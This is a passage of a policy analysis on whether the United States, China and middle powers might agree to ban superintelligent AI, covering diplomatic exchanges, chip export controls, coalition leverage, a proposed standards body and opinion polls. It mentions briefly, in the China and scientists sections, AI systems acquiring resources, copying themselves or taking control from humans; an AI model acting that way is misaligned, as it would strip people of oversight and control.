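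China also promotes open-source AI, publishing models' weights so that anyone can run or modify them. At the September summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, Xi proposed an open-source AI initiative and promised to set up a shared community for it, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*. This is hard to reconcile with a ban, because published weights can't be recalled and each stronger open model gives a secret project a better starting point. A treaty would probably have to stop China from publishing its most capable models, even though free models are one of the most attractive things it can offer poorer countries.

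### The reply to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026).

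Guo was probably rejecting the idea that China is dangerous, though in English he sounds as if he was dismissing the danger of AI. In Chinese, he objected to people spreading "threat narratives" of various kinds, and Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) describes the question as one about American companies that call China's AI progress a threat to the United States.

Amodei had given him good reason by urging Washington, in the same essay, to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China, act against smugglers, and limit China's remote use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, though he accepted that slowing AI globally would require China's cooperation.

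Bloomberg then asked the ministry to clarify its view of the slowdown and the risks. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*, Guo said the speed of development made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He pointed to the third edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had released the day before. The first edition, from 2024, already listed the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to take control from humans. So loss of control has been an official concern in China for at least two years, although the framework is guidance rather than law.

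Guo neither supported a slowdown nor ruled one out. He said that no country or company could solve the problem alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) has his fuller remarks). Trump rejects "globalist" rules, so the two governments disagree about where to negotiate, even before discussing what to limit.

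### Why limits might suit the party

The Communist Party doesn't tolerate powerful organisations it can't direct, and it couldn't direct an AI beyond human control either. Since 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots with the authorities and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks (Associated Press, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). If Xi decided on a ban, he would not need the support of 60 senators, as a US president might, and he could punish a disobedient company quickly.

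The same habits could also make the party overconfident. Leaders who can make any company obey may assume they could control its software too. A ban would also require them to let foreign inspectors near computers that the security services use, and a secretive government has more reason than most to refuse this.

China also has a more calculating motive to support a ban. Its shortage of the most advanced chips puts it at a disadvantage in the race, and the game described earlier suggests that a state likely to lose gains more from calling the race off.

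Much of China's AI policy also concerns uses that a ban on superintelligence would still allow. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the government set targets of 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Factory robots and hospital software could do a lot to meet those targets without being superintelligent.

However, some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. A ban's detailed terms could also hurt firms with more modest plans. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so under that treaty DeepSeek could not train a successor on the same scale. A government interested mainly in applications might accept a ban on superintelligence but still find that limit intolerable.

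### A freeze in second place

China is behind the United States in AI, so it has reason to ask who would benefit from an American proposal that everyone stop. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China, the Los Angeles Times reports. The Global Times often takes a harder line than the government's diplomats, but they have made similar complaints. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised exclusive technology blocs that protect the monopoly of "individual great powers", according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026).

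The game gives a rough idea of how much this resentment matters. In the original version, both states get 0 when both stop, and China does better under a freeze than by racing alone once the risk of catastrophe is above 9%. Suppose instead that China values a freeze at −20 because it thinks a freeze would leave America permanently ahead. At a 10% risk, racing alone is worth −10, so China would prefer to break the ban even if it were certain that the United States was keeping it. The risk would have to be above about 11% for China to prefer the freeze, or about 15% if a freeze seemed as bad as losing the race outright (−60). Unequal terms can therefore ruin an agreement, but a Chinese leader who put the risk at 20% would still have reason to accept them.

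China's nuclear history supports both readings. It denounced the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests as an attempt by the existing powers to keep their monopoly, and tested its first bomb the next year. In 1996, it signed the comprehensive test ban even though it had carried out far fewer tests than the United States. By then it had a working arsenal and had just finished a last series of tests. This suggests that China might accept an AI freeze while behind the United States once it felt secure enough, which could mean waiting until its AI could deter or defend against America's.

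### What Chinese scientists and scholars say

Some of China's most senior computer scientists want superintelligence prohibited, at least for now. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University professor and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025. So did Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Both had joined Western researchers in Beijing in March 2024 in proposing "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

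Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that humans had not given a future superintelligence any practical reason to protect them.

These people are not dissidents; Xi publicly praised Yao's work in a letter in 2024. Yao's signature suggests that a Chinese scientist can call for a prohibition without ending his career, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

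Other influential scientists have instead urged China to pursue AGI. In 2023, Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, proposed giving it the priority China once gave to its first nuclear weapons and satellite. His proposal is especially likely to appeal to officials who think the country's safety depends on catching up.

Policy scholars also differ about American motives. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, an AI governance centre at Fudan University (2026) said that the long-term prospects for cooperation remained "promising" and that the meeting had made dialogue on AI more pragmatic. Asia Times (2026) reports that commentators and state media were more suspicious, saying that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If that were true, China's position would improve with time, and a freeze would stop it while it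 was gaining the advantage. The commentators also expected more American controls, which they thought would only speed up China's efforts to become self-sufficient.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American technology restrictions. Presidents Xi and Biden met in Lima that November and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

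The commitment was easy to make because neither country was proposing to let AI launch its missiles. Verifying it would be almost impossible, since an inspector would have to examine the command systems that each side guards most closely. It mattered mainly because two nuclear rivals had agreed on one thing that AI must not do.

The subject came up again under Trump at the Beijing summit in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two countries established the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", and that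 it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

A week before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the two sides would use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

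Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs the main unresolved issue.

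### Comparing the two sides' words

The American and Chinese accounts overlap but differ in wording and emphasis. The Chinese entry for November shows the position Fu had already taken at the United Nations.

| Occasion | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same commitment |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence"; AI always under human control |
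| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans "always be involved" in military decisions | Humans must always hold the final power of decision in military AI (Fu, 23 September) |

The White House said the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Chinese officials kept using "AI". On 28 September, Guo called the new forum an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence, as quoted in *中方：願同美方開展人工智能等領域對話溝通*, a report by the Hong Kong news agency 中評社. The difference in wording matters little for chatbots or military software, but it could cause confusion if the two governments ever tried to restrict superintelligence in the strict sense.

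A reporter suggested to Guo that the channel reflected the American preference for a narrow scheme of warnings between particular parties, while China had favoured broader rules to keep AI under human control. Asked whether China was changing its position, Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel and said that China was also willing to talk to the United States. So Beijing's preference for the UN doesn't rule out a deal between the two powers, which is the only kind that Trump seems likely to consider.

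Washington adopted a Chinese phrase in return. Xi had promoted a relationship of "constructive strategic stability" since May, and the White House used a version of the phrase in May and September. The full September version called for a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Guo used the same three words when he explained why the AI talks mattered. By November, Bessent was speaking only of "balance and reciprocity".

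The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), interprets China's talk of strategic stability as an attempt to extend the trade truce and gain time, partly by forestalling new export controls, though the wording may be only a speechwriter's choice. If CSIS is right, Beijing would regard new chip restrictions as a breach of the relationship on which the AI talks depend.

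The account of the military understanding is even less exact. In one interview, Bessent said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target. The other two might let the drone choose on its own, as long as a person had ordered the wider operation. Requiring humans to be "involved" is also weaker than Fu's demand that they have the final say, because an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is involved.

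Accounts of these summits from only one government warrant some caution. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that after the May summit, the White House claimed the leaders had agreed on Iran and on North Korea's nuclear weapons, but Chinese statements affirmed neither. The September channel is better established because both governments confirmed it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent's claim is also plausible because it matches what Fu had said China wanted, though this also means that Beijing conceded little.

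Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." His claim about China doesn't fit what Guo had said nine days before the summit about strengthening safeguards. It is closer to the truth if Trump meant only that neither government was asking for a limit.

### What the agreements leave out

None of these agreements limits AI development. They set no compute threshold and ban no type of system. Neither government has to declare its chips, admit inspectors or tell the other about large training runs. Either could start building superintelligence without breaking its promises, as long as a person stayed involved in nuclear and major military decisions.

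The military understandings are much easier to accept than a ban because they cover how a government uses AI rather than what it may build. A government that requires a general to approve an attack can still give that general the best targeting software in the world, and it could keep improving the software without breaking either promise.

The dialogue could still help a ban indirectly. If American and Chinese experts compared how they test models and found the same dangerous behaviour in both countries' systems, the two governments might agree more closely about the risk. That would do more for a ban than another general statement about human control. But officials would first have to share real test results, including embarrassing ones, and each side may fear the other will use them to improve its own models or weapons.

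The incident channel could also help. If an American AI system accidentally broke into Chinese computers, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. Under a ban, officials could use the same channel to ask about a suspicious data centre, but they would need agreed rules on when to call and what to disclose, which Berkowitz found missing.

### Chips, trust and leverage

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By November 2026, the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could buy with a licence was Nvidia's H200, a generation behind the best. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. After the summit, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because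 it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Beijing finds it hard to separate an American proposal to make AI safe from an American effort to keep China behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a New York think tank, asked in the Los Angeles Times, if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

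The United States also distrusts China. American agencies accuse Chinese developers of unauthorized "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a better one. China's Commerce Ministry replied that many companies do this and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. In April, Guo had called American claims about stolen AI technology "utterly groundless" and demanded an end to "technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). If the United States thinks China steals its models, it will hesitate to let Chinese inspectors into the buildings that hold them.

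Even so, the controls give Washington something to trade. If they work, they should also make China keener on a permanent ban. In the earlier game, a follower with a 20% chance of winning preferred a joint stop even to a perfectly safe race. But the controls would also give the United States less reason to agree to a ban. If they cut China's chance of winning from 40% to 20%, the United States would prefer a joint stop only if the risk were above about 6.4%, instead of 3.5%.

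It is unclear how much China would concede for relief from the chip controls. Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". That estimate deserves some caution, because he has an interest in saying that the controls work. The lack of orders is better evidence. If China is passing up chips it is already allowed to buy, an offer to sell more of them won't win much in return. Better chips, or a promise of no further restrictions, might be worth more to Beijing, but Washington made such a promise harder to believe by tightening the rules just before a summit.

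This leverage will also shrink as Chinese factories improve, and verification will get harder. Inspectors can track new chips fairly easily as long as a few foreign companies make nearly all the advanced ones. A large Chinese chip industry would add factories that, without a treaty, only Chinese officials could inspect. Controls that push China towards self-sufficiency may therefore weaken one of the best tools for enforcing a ban, although they also delay China's ability to race on equal terms.

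The two governments could try to exchange chips for inspections. The United States would relax its export controls, and China would put both the imported chips and its own in monitored data centres. This would give China something valuable in return for stopping, and partly answer the complaint that a ban would freeze it in second place. But if the agreement collapsed, China would keep the chips. American negotiators would probably want to deliver them slowly, while Chinese negotiators, after years of tightening restrictions, would want as many as possible before letting inspectors in.

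## Could other states bring about a ban, or block one?

A deal to trade chips for inspections would involve more than two governments, since the chips depend on factories and machinery in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. These are middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China that have some economic, technical or diplomatic influence in AI. Few middle powers could hope to build superintelligence first, so a ban would require them to give up less than the leaders would.

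In the game described earlier, a state that comes second loses 60 points even if superintelligence is perfectly safe. A state outside the race that expected the same loss would want a ban at any level of risk. An American ally might instead expect to share in an American victory, but if its share were worth 20 points, it would still prefer a ban once the risk of catastrophe passed about 2%. America, if it led with an 80% chance of winning, wouldn't prefer a ban until the risk passed about 6%. At risks between about 2% and 6%, its allies would therefore want a ban that it didn't.

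### What each group could offer or withhold

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have the most obvious power, because nobody can currently make frontier AI chips at scale without them. A ban would also reduce their sales, since data centres could still buy chips to run existing models but would have less reason to buy a new generation every year. Many Taiwanese also believe that the world's dependence on their factories gives the United States a reason to defend the island, and weaker demand might erode that protection. But a ban would spare Taiwan an AI race in which the United States or China might be tempted to attack the other's chip supply.

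The suppliers are closely tied to Washington. According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, 15 countries have signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles through a separate arrangement. Qatar and Norway contribute money to the same network.

The European Union's power comes from its market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw such a model. Under a ban, Europe would give up better AI products, but it has little chance of leading the world in AI anyway. India has a huge market too, but it may distrust a ban. It never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and it could object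 in the same way to an agreement that left America and China permanently ahead in AI.

The Gulf states offer energy, land and capital. In Abu Dhabi, Emirati and American companies are planning a five-gigawatt AI campus, hundreds of times the power that 10,000 H100s need. Under a ban, the owners could still run existing models there, but their returns would probably be lower. If the Gulf states stayed outside a ban, companies that had to stop training at home could move there. The US government could prevent this by refusing to license the chip exports, but a coalition without the United States would find the move much harder to prevent.

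France and Britain would have to consider their own AI developers. The MIRI draft's training limit would restrict Mistral, the leading French developer, whose largest shareholder is the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading laboratories, but its American owner could move the work to California.

Russia has no leading AI company and sanctions restrict its supply of chips, so it would give up little under a ban. A ban would also remove the danger of an American superintelligence neutralising its nuclear missiles. But Russia might demand relief from sanctions in return for joining, and few governments would trust its declarations. It could also veto any attempt by the UN Security Council to punish a violator.

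### What leaders signed at the UN

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at the United Nations. Its signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

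A meeting after a model has crossed a threshold would come too late for anyone who thinks such a model should never exist. The leaders didn't say what the thresholds would be, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that their statement isn't binding. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale* reports that they didn't ask for a halt or a slowdown either.

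The list of supporters still helps show who might join something stronger. Hindustan Times counts 22 leaders, including the German chancellor, the Canadian prime minister and the president of the European Commission. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) lists the Netherlands, and the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain signed too. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. Asianet Newsable doesn't mention Japan, South Korea or India among the signatories either, so it seems few of the chip suppliers signed.

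Stubb would like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN. But he told Politico, according to DCNews, that he was leaving the form open so that nobody would reject it merely for being under the UN. Støre thought the G7 and G20 could be more focused. They have good reason to look beyond the UN. A speaker at a UN gathering in Geneva, quoted by Tech Policy Press, called agreement among 193 member states "almost impossible".

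The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went slightly further than the signatories when he called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked every country to license AI companies, stop work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Governments could take all of these steps without a treaty.

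### Britain's bill and the prime minister's compact

Three days after Alex Sobel introduced his bill, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing". The government replied that the bill wasn't the right approach.

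That refusal will probably stop the bill. Backbench bills usually fail for lack of government support and parliamentary time, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Ten-minute rule bills usually wait behind others on a Friday, and once time runs out, a single MP can block one by shouting "Object". The government had also recently rejected a legal "kill switch" for AI models, according to Mondaq, so it was resisting even measures much milder than a ban.

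The bill would oblige ministers to seek a worldwide prohibition, and its supporters have kept pressing for one. Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer who signed the letter, asked which governments Britain was talking to about regulating superintelligence. In reply, the minister mentioned shared research and a network of testing institutes but no talks on a limit (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to call for restrictions and an international agreement in a Commons debate (Mansfield, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, 2026).

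On 30 November, Burnham made AI safety the main aim of Britain's G20 year. He cited a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it. He told MPs that "humans have to remain in control of this technology", according to the transcript published by the committee member who questioned him (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

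Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and AI that serves the public (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The first principle says that AI should do what people want and that they should be able to step in when it goes wrong. A superintelligence nobody could control would violate this. The principle would become a ban if it required developers to stop until they could prove control, but Burnham didn't say that they must.

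The G20 includes both leading powers, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, so its agreement would carry more weight than the Finnish and Norwegian call. But it works by consensus, so Trump effectively has a veto. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's plan with Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham accepts the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

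Britain's best asset may be expertise. Its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, and Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Britain could gain more leverage by working on open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. That might give it more influence in the negotiations, but it would also give Britain more to lose from a ban and spread models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

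### The Canadian campaign

Canadian legislators have signed a campaign statement but have not introduced a bill. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. A copy from June 2026 lists the Liberal MPs Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, four Conservative MPs, an independent and four senators. Martin Champoux signed for all the Bloc Québécois MPs. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* counts more than 30 supporters, so Champoux's signature probably represents over half of them.

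ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months, and its staff have testified to parliamentary committees. According to the House of Commons transcript, a witness told the ethics committee that Canada should ban superintelligence within its borders and that an international agreement should also restrict self-improving AI. Prime Minister Mark Carney has signed only the milder call at the UN.

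ControlAI, which wrote Sobel's bill, also published the letter to Burnham and advised on the American bill. When Philip Hunt, a Labour peer, asked the government in January about an international moratorium, he acknowledged ControlAI's support (Parallel Parliament (2026)). The activity in several parliaments is therefore partly the work of one organisation, so each country is not independent evidence of a growing movement. The politicians still chose to sign, but it is unclear how many would have done so unprompted. In Germany, the campaign had one named supporter in April 2026, and its statement, apparently copied from the Canadian page, still called for Canada to negotiate.

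### Could a coalition start without the two leaders?

Miotti proposes "a coalition of strong countries" that would ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it. Members would make bilateral agreements, back them with deterrence, and use the West's control of chips to check compliance. He wants the United States in the coalition from the start. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, thinks Britain could lead, citing its part in negotiating treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and landmines. But the United States, China and Russia stayed out of the landmine treaty, and a superintelligence ban they ignored would fail at its main purpose.

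Middle powers could begin work on a ban before the United States and China joined. They could agree on a definition, train inspectors, test monitoring equipment in their own data centres, and pass laws against superintelligence that would take effect once enough other countries had done the same. An American president who later wanted a ban could then join an existing agreement. Domestic bans would also prevent these countries from becoming competitors themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that such competitors would otherwise catch up within a couple of years of an American and Chinese halt.

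Forcing the leaders to join is harder. Suppose a coalition could penalize either power for racing, through tariffs, lost customers or withheld parts. The table shows how confident a government would have to be that its rival would hold back before stopping became the better choice. The penalty is on the game's scale, where being the only state with superintelligence is worth 100.

| Risk of catastrophe | No penalty | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 50 |
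|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Races regardless | Races regardless | Races regardless |
| 5% | Races regardless | Races regardless | 84% |
| 10% | 88% | 63% | 27% |
| 20% | 35% | 24% | 8% |

A moderate penalty doesn't sway a government that thinks the risk is small, but it could make a large difference to one that is already worried and doesn't trust its rival. Middle powers might therefore help to close a deal that both leaders partly wanted, even if they couldn't impose one. This assumes they would punish both sides equally, and Beijing would have reason to doubt that a coalition made up mostly of American allies would do so.

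Market access is a weak form of pressure for bringing about a ban. AI companies need customers to pay for their training runs, so losing European customers would hurt them and might frighten investors. But a government that wanted superintelligence for military reasons could pay for it out of taxes and never sell it. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover military systems.

Withholding supplies is more promising because it affects what a state can build. If the Netherlands stopped selling and servicing ASML's machines, and Taiwan and South Korea stopped shipping chips and memory, growth in computing power would slow sharply everywhere. The United States could make up some of the loss, since TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona and the American company Micron makes the kind of memory they need. The United States and China would also keep the millions of chips they already have. Much of the leverage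 over China is already in use. The Dutch approved the sale of one of ASML's most advanced machines to a Chinese customer in 2018, but under American pressure they let the licence lapse before ASML had shipped the machine.

### What retaliation would cost

The United States could respond to a supply embargo with one of its own. ASML's most advanced machines depend on a light source made in San Diego, so the US government could stop the Dutch company from building them. The United States also guarantees the security of most of the countries that would have to join the embargo. Taiwan, for example, would be very unlikely to cut off the country it counts on to help it resist a Chinese invasion.

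Trump has already threatened countries over much milder measures. In August 2025, he threatened to raise tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies, and to restrict their access to American chips. Two months earlier, Canada had dropped a tax on digital services two days after he broke off trade talks over it. The Canadian government gave way on a tax, so it would find it very hard to keep American AI companies out of its market.

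China retaliates as well. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system in 2016, China restricted group tourism and closed many stores owned by a South Korean retailer. In 2025, the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months.

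Threats to cut off supplies can sometimes change US policy. In October 2025, China announced broad controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but by the end of the month the two countries had agreed to a truce, in which the United States suspended a new export-control rule. However, China could survive a trade war with the United States, and it was asking for far less than an end to superintelligence research. The Netherlands would need many partners to attempt something similar, and each would be tempted to make a separate deal with the United States.

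### Trager's alternative

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued in Foreign Affairs on 3 December that there is currently little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI (Trager, 2026). He thinks a more modest start would achieve more, and proposes an international standards body that governments could set up within months by a declaration at a summit.

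His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The FATF assesses whether countries regulate their banks properly, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that don't on a grey list or a blacklist. Banks then avoid blacklisted countries for fear of fines and of losing access to dollars. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply the standards.

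An AI body would work similarly. Members would agree on safety standards, write them into their own laws, and trade AI technology only with countries that met them. The laws would be easy to check because they are public, and cloud companies and developers would supply information about what was happening in practice. Trager suggests that the standards could rule out models that pose serious biological risks, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. If a country fell short, the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan chipmaking materials.

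This avoids some of the problems of a ban. Foreign inspectors would not enter American or Chinese data centres, and Trump would not need 67 Senate votes to join. It could also include Taiwan, which isn't a UN member and could hardly sign a UN treaty over China's objections, but already belongs to the FATF's regional partner for Asia and the Pacific as "Chinese Taipei".

Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join, especially if their trading partners do, but the FATF's record offers limited support for this. The United States helped to found the FATF, and countries fear its lists because the United States controls the dollar. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but didn't blacklist it, despite Ukraine's requests. In recent years its blacklist has consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Blacklisting the United States over AI would be much bolder, and the suppliers would face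 the same retaliation as under a ban.

Washington may be more willing to join a body it leads. At the G7, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a "U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings. Such a body would suit American companies better than Trager's version, but it would give China little reason to join.

Supporters of a ban could still find the body Trager proposes useful. Its members would learn which training runs were taking place and agree on what AI must not do, and they could later add a limit on computing power to the standards. But governments might adopt the easy standards, declare the problem solved and never agree to the more difficult limit on computing power. If superintelligence is only a few years away, spending those years comparing national laws would also leave very little time to negotiate a ban.

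## How many people support a ban, and how much does the wording matter?

Politicians who negotiated any of these agreements would have to defend them to voters. Campaigners say that most voters already want a ban, and some polls support this claim. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 82% of likely American voters agreed in June 2026 that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. That is close to the first condition in the Statement on Superintelligence. But in the same survey, only 21% chose a ban on AI more powerful than today's over mandatory safety standards.

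### What the polls measure

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found the strongest support for an actual ban. In September 2026 it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal, and Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed. Someone who wanted only the proposal's temporary pause, or just wanted Congress to do something, would probably have supported the whole package.

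A permanent ban looked much less popular a year earlier. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, 30% of American adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. About another 34% would allow it only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds these groups together and reports 64%. That is a fair measure of support for the institute's own Statement, which is also conditional, but it is more than twice the support for a permanent ban.

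Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, ran another poll on the subject at the end of September 2026. Of 1,000 registered voters, 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The question was about companies, so the result doesn't show what voters would think of a government project. It also doesn't show how many would support a ban, since people oppose many things that they wouldn't make illegal.

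Support for a pause varies a good deal between polls. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports 67% support in the summer of 2025. A Public First poll for Politico in September 2026 found much lower support. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know.

Later that month, 64% of adults told the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, that AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Someone can think that without wanting development to stop, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* suggests that most Americans would slow AI down but not stop it.

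Safety rules are even more popular. Quinnipiac University found 86% in favour of independent safety standards even if development slowed. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters called federal regulation of AI extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Support was lower, at 57%, when the campaign group Demand Progress asked about more government oversight if it meant slower progress (Demand Progress, 2025, *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules*).

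The table lists measures roughly from strictest to mildest. The last column identifies pollsters and sponsors with a known interest in the answer.

| Poll | Question | Result | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2,000 adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 30% never; about 34% once confirmed safe and controllable; 16% as companies do now, or faster | Sponsor campaigns for a ban |
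| Bryson Gillette, 1,000 registered voters, late September 2026 | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed | Firm has polled for a group that wants a ban |
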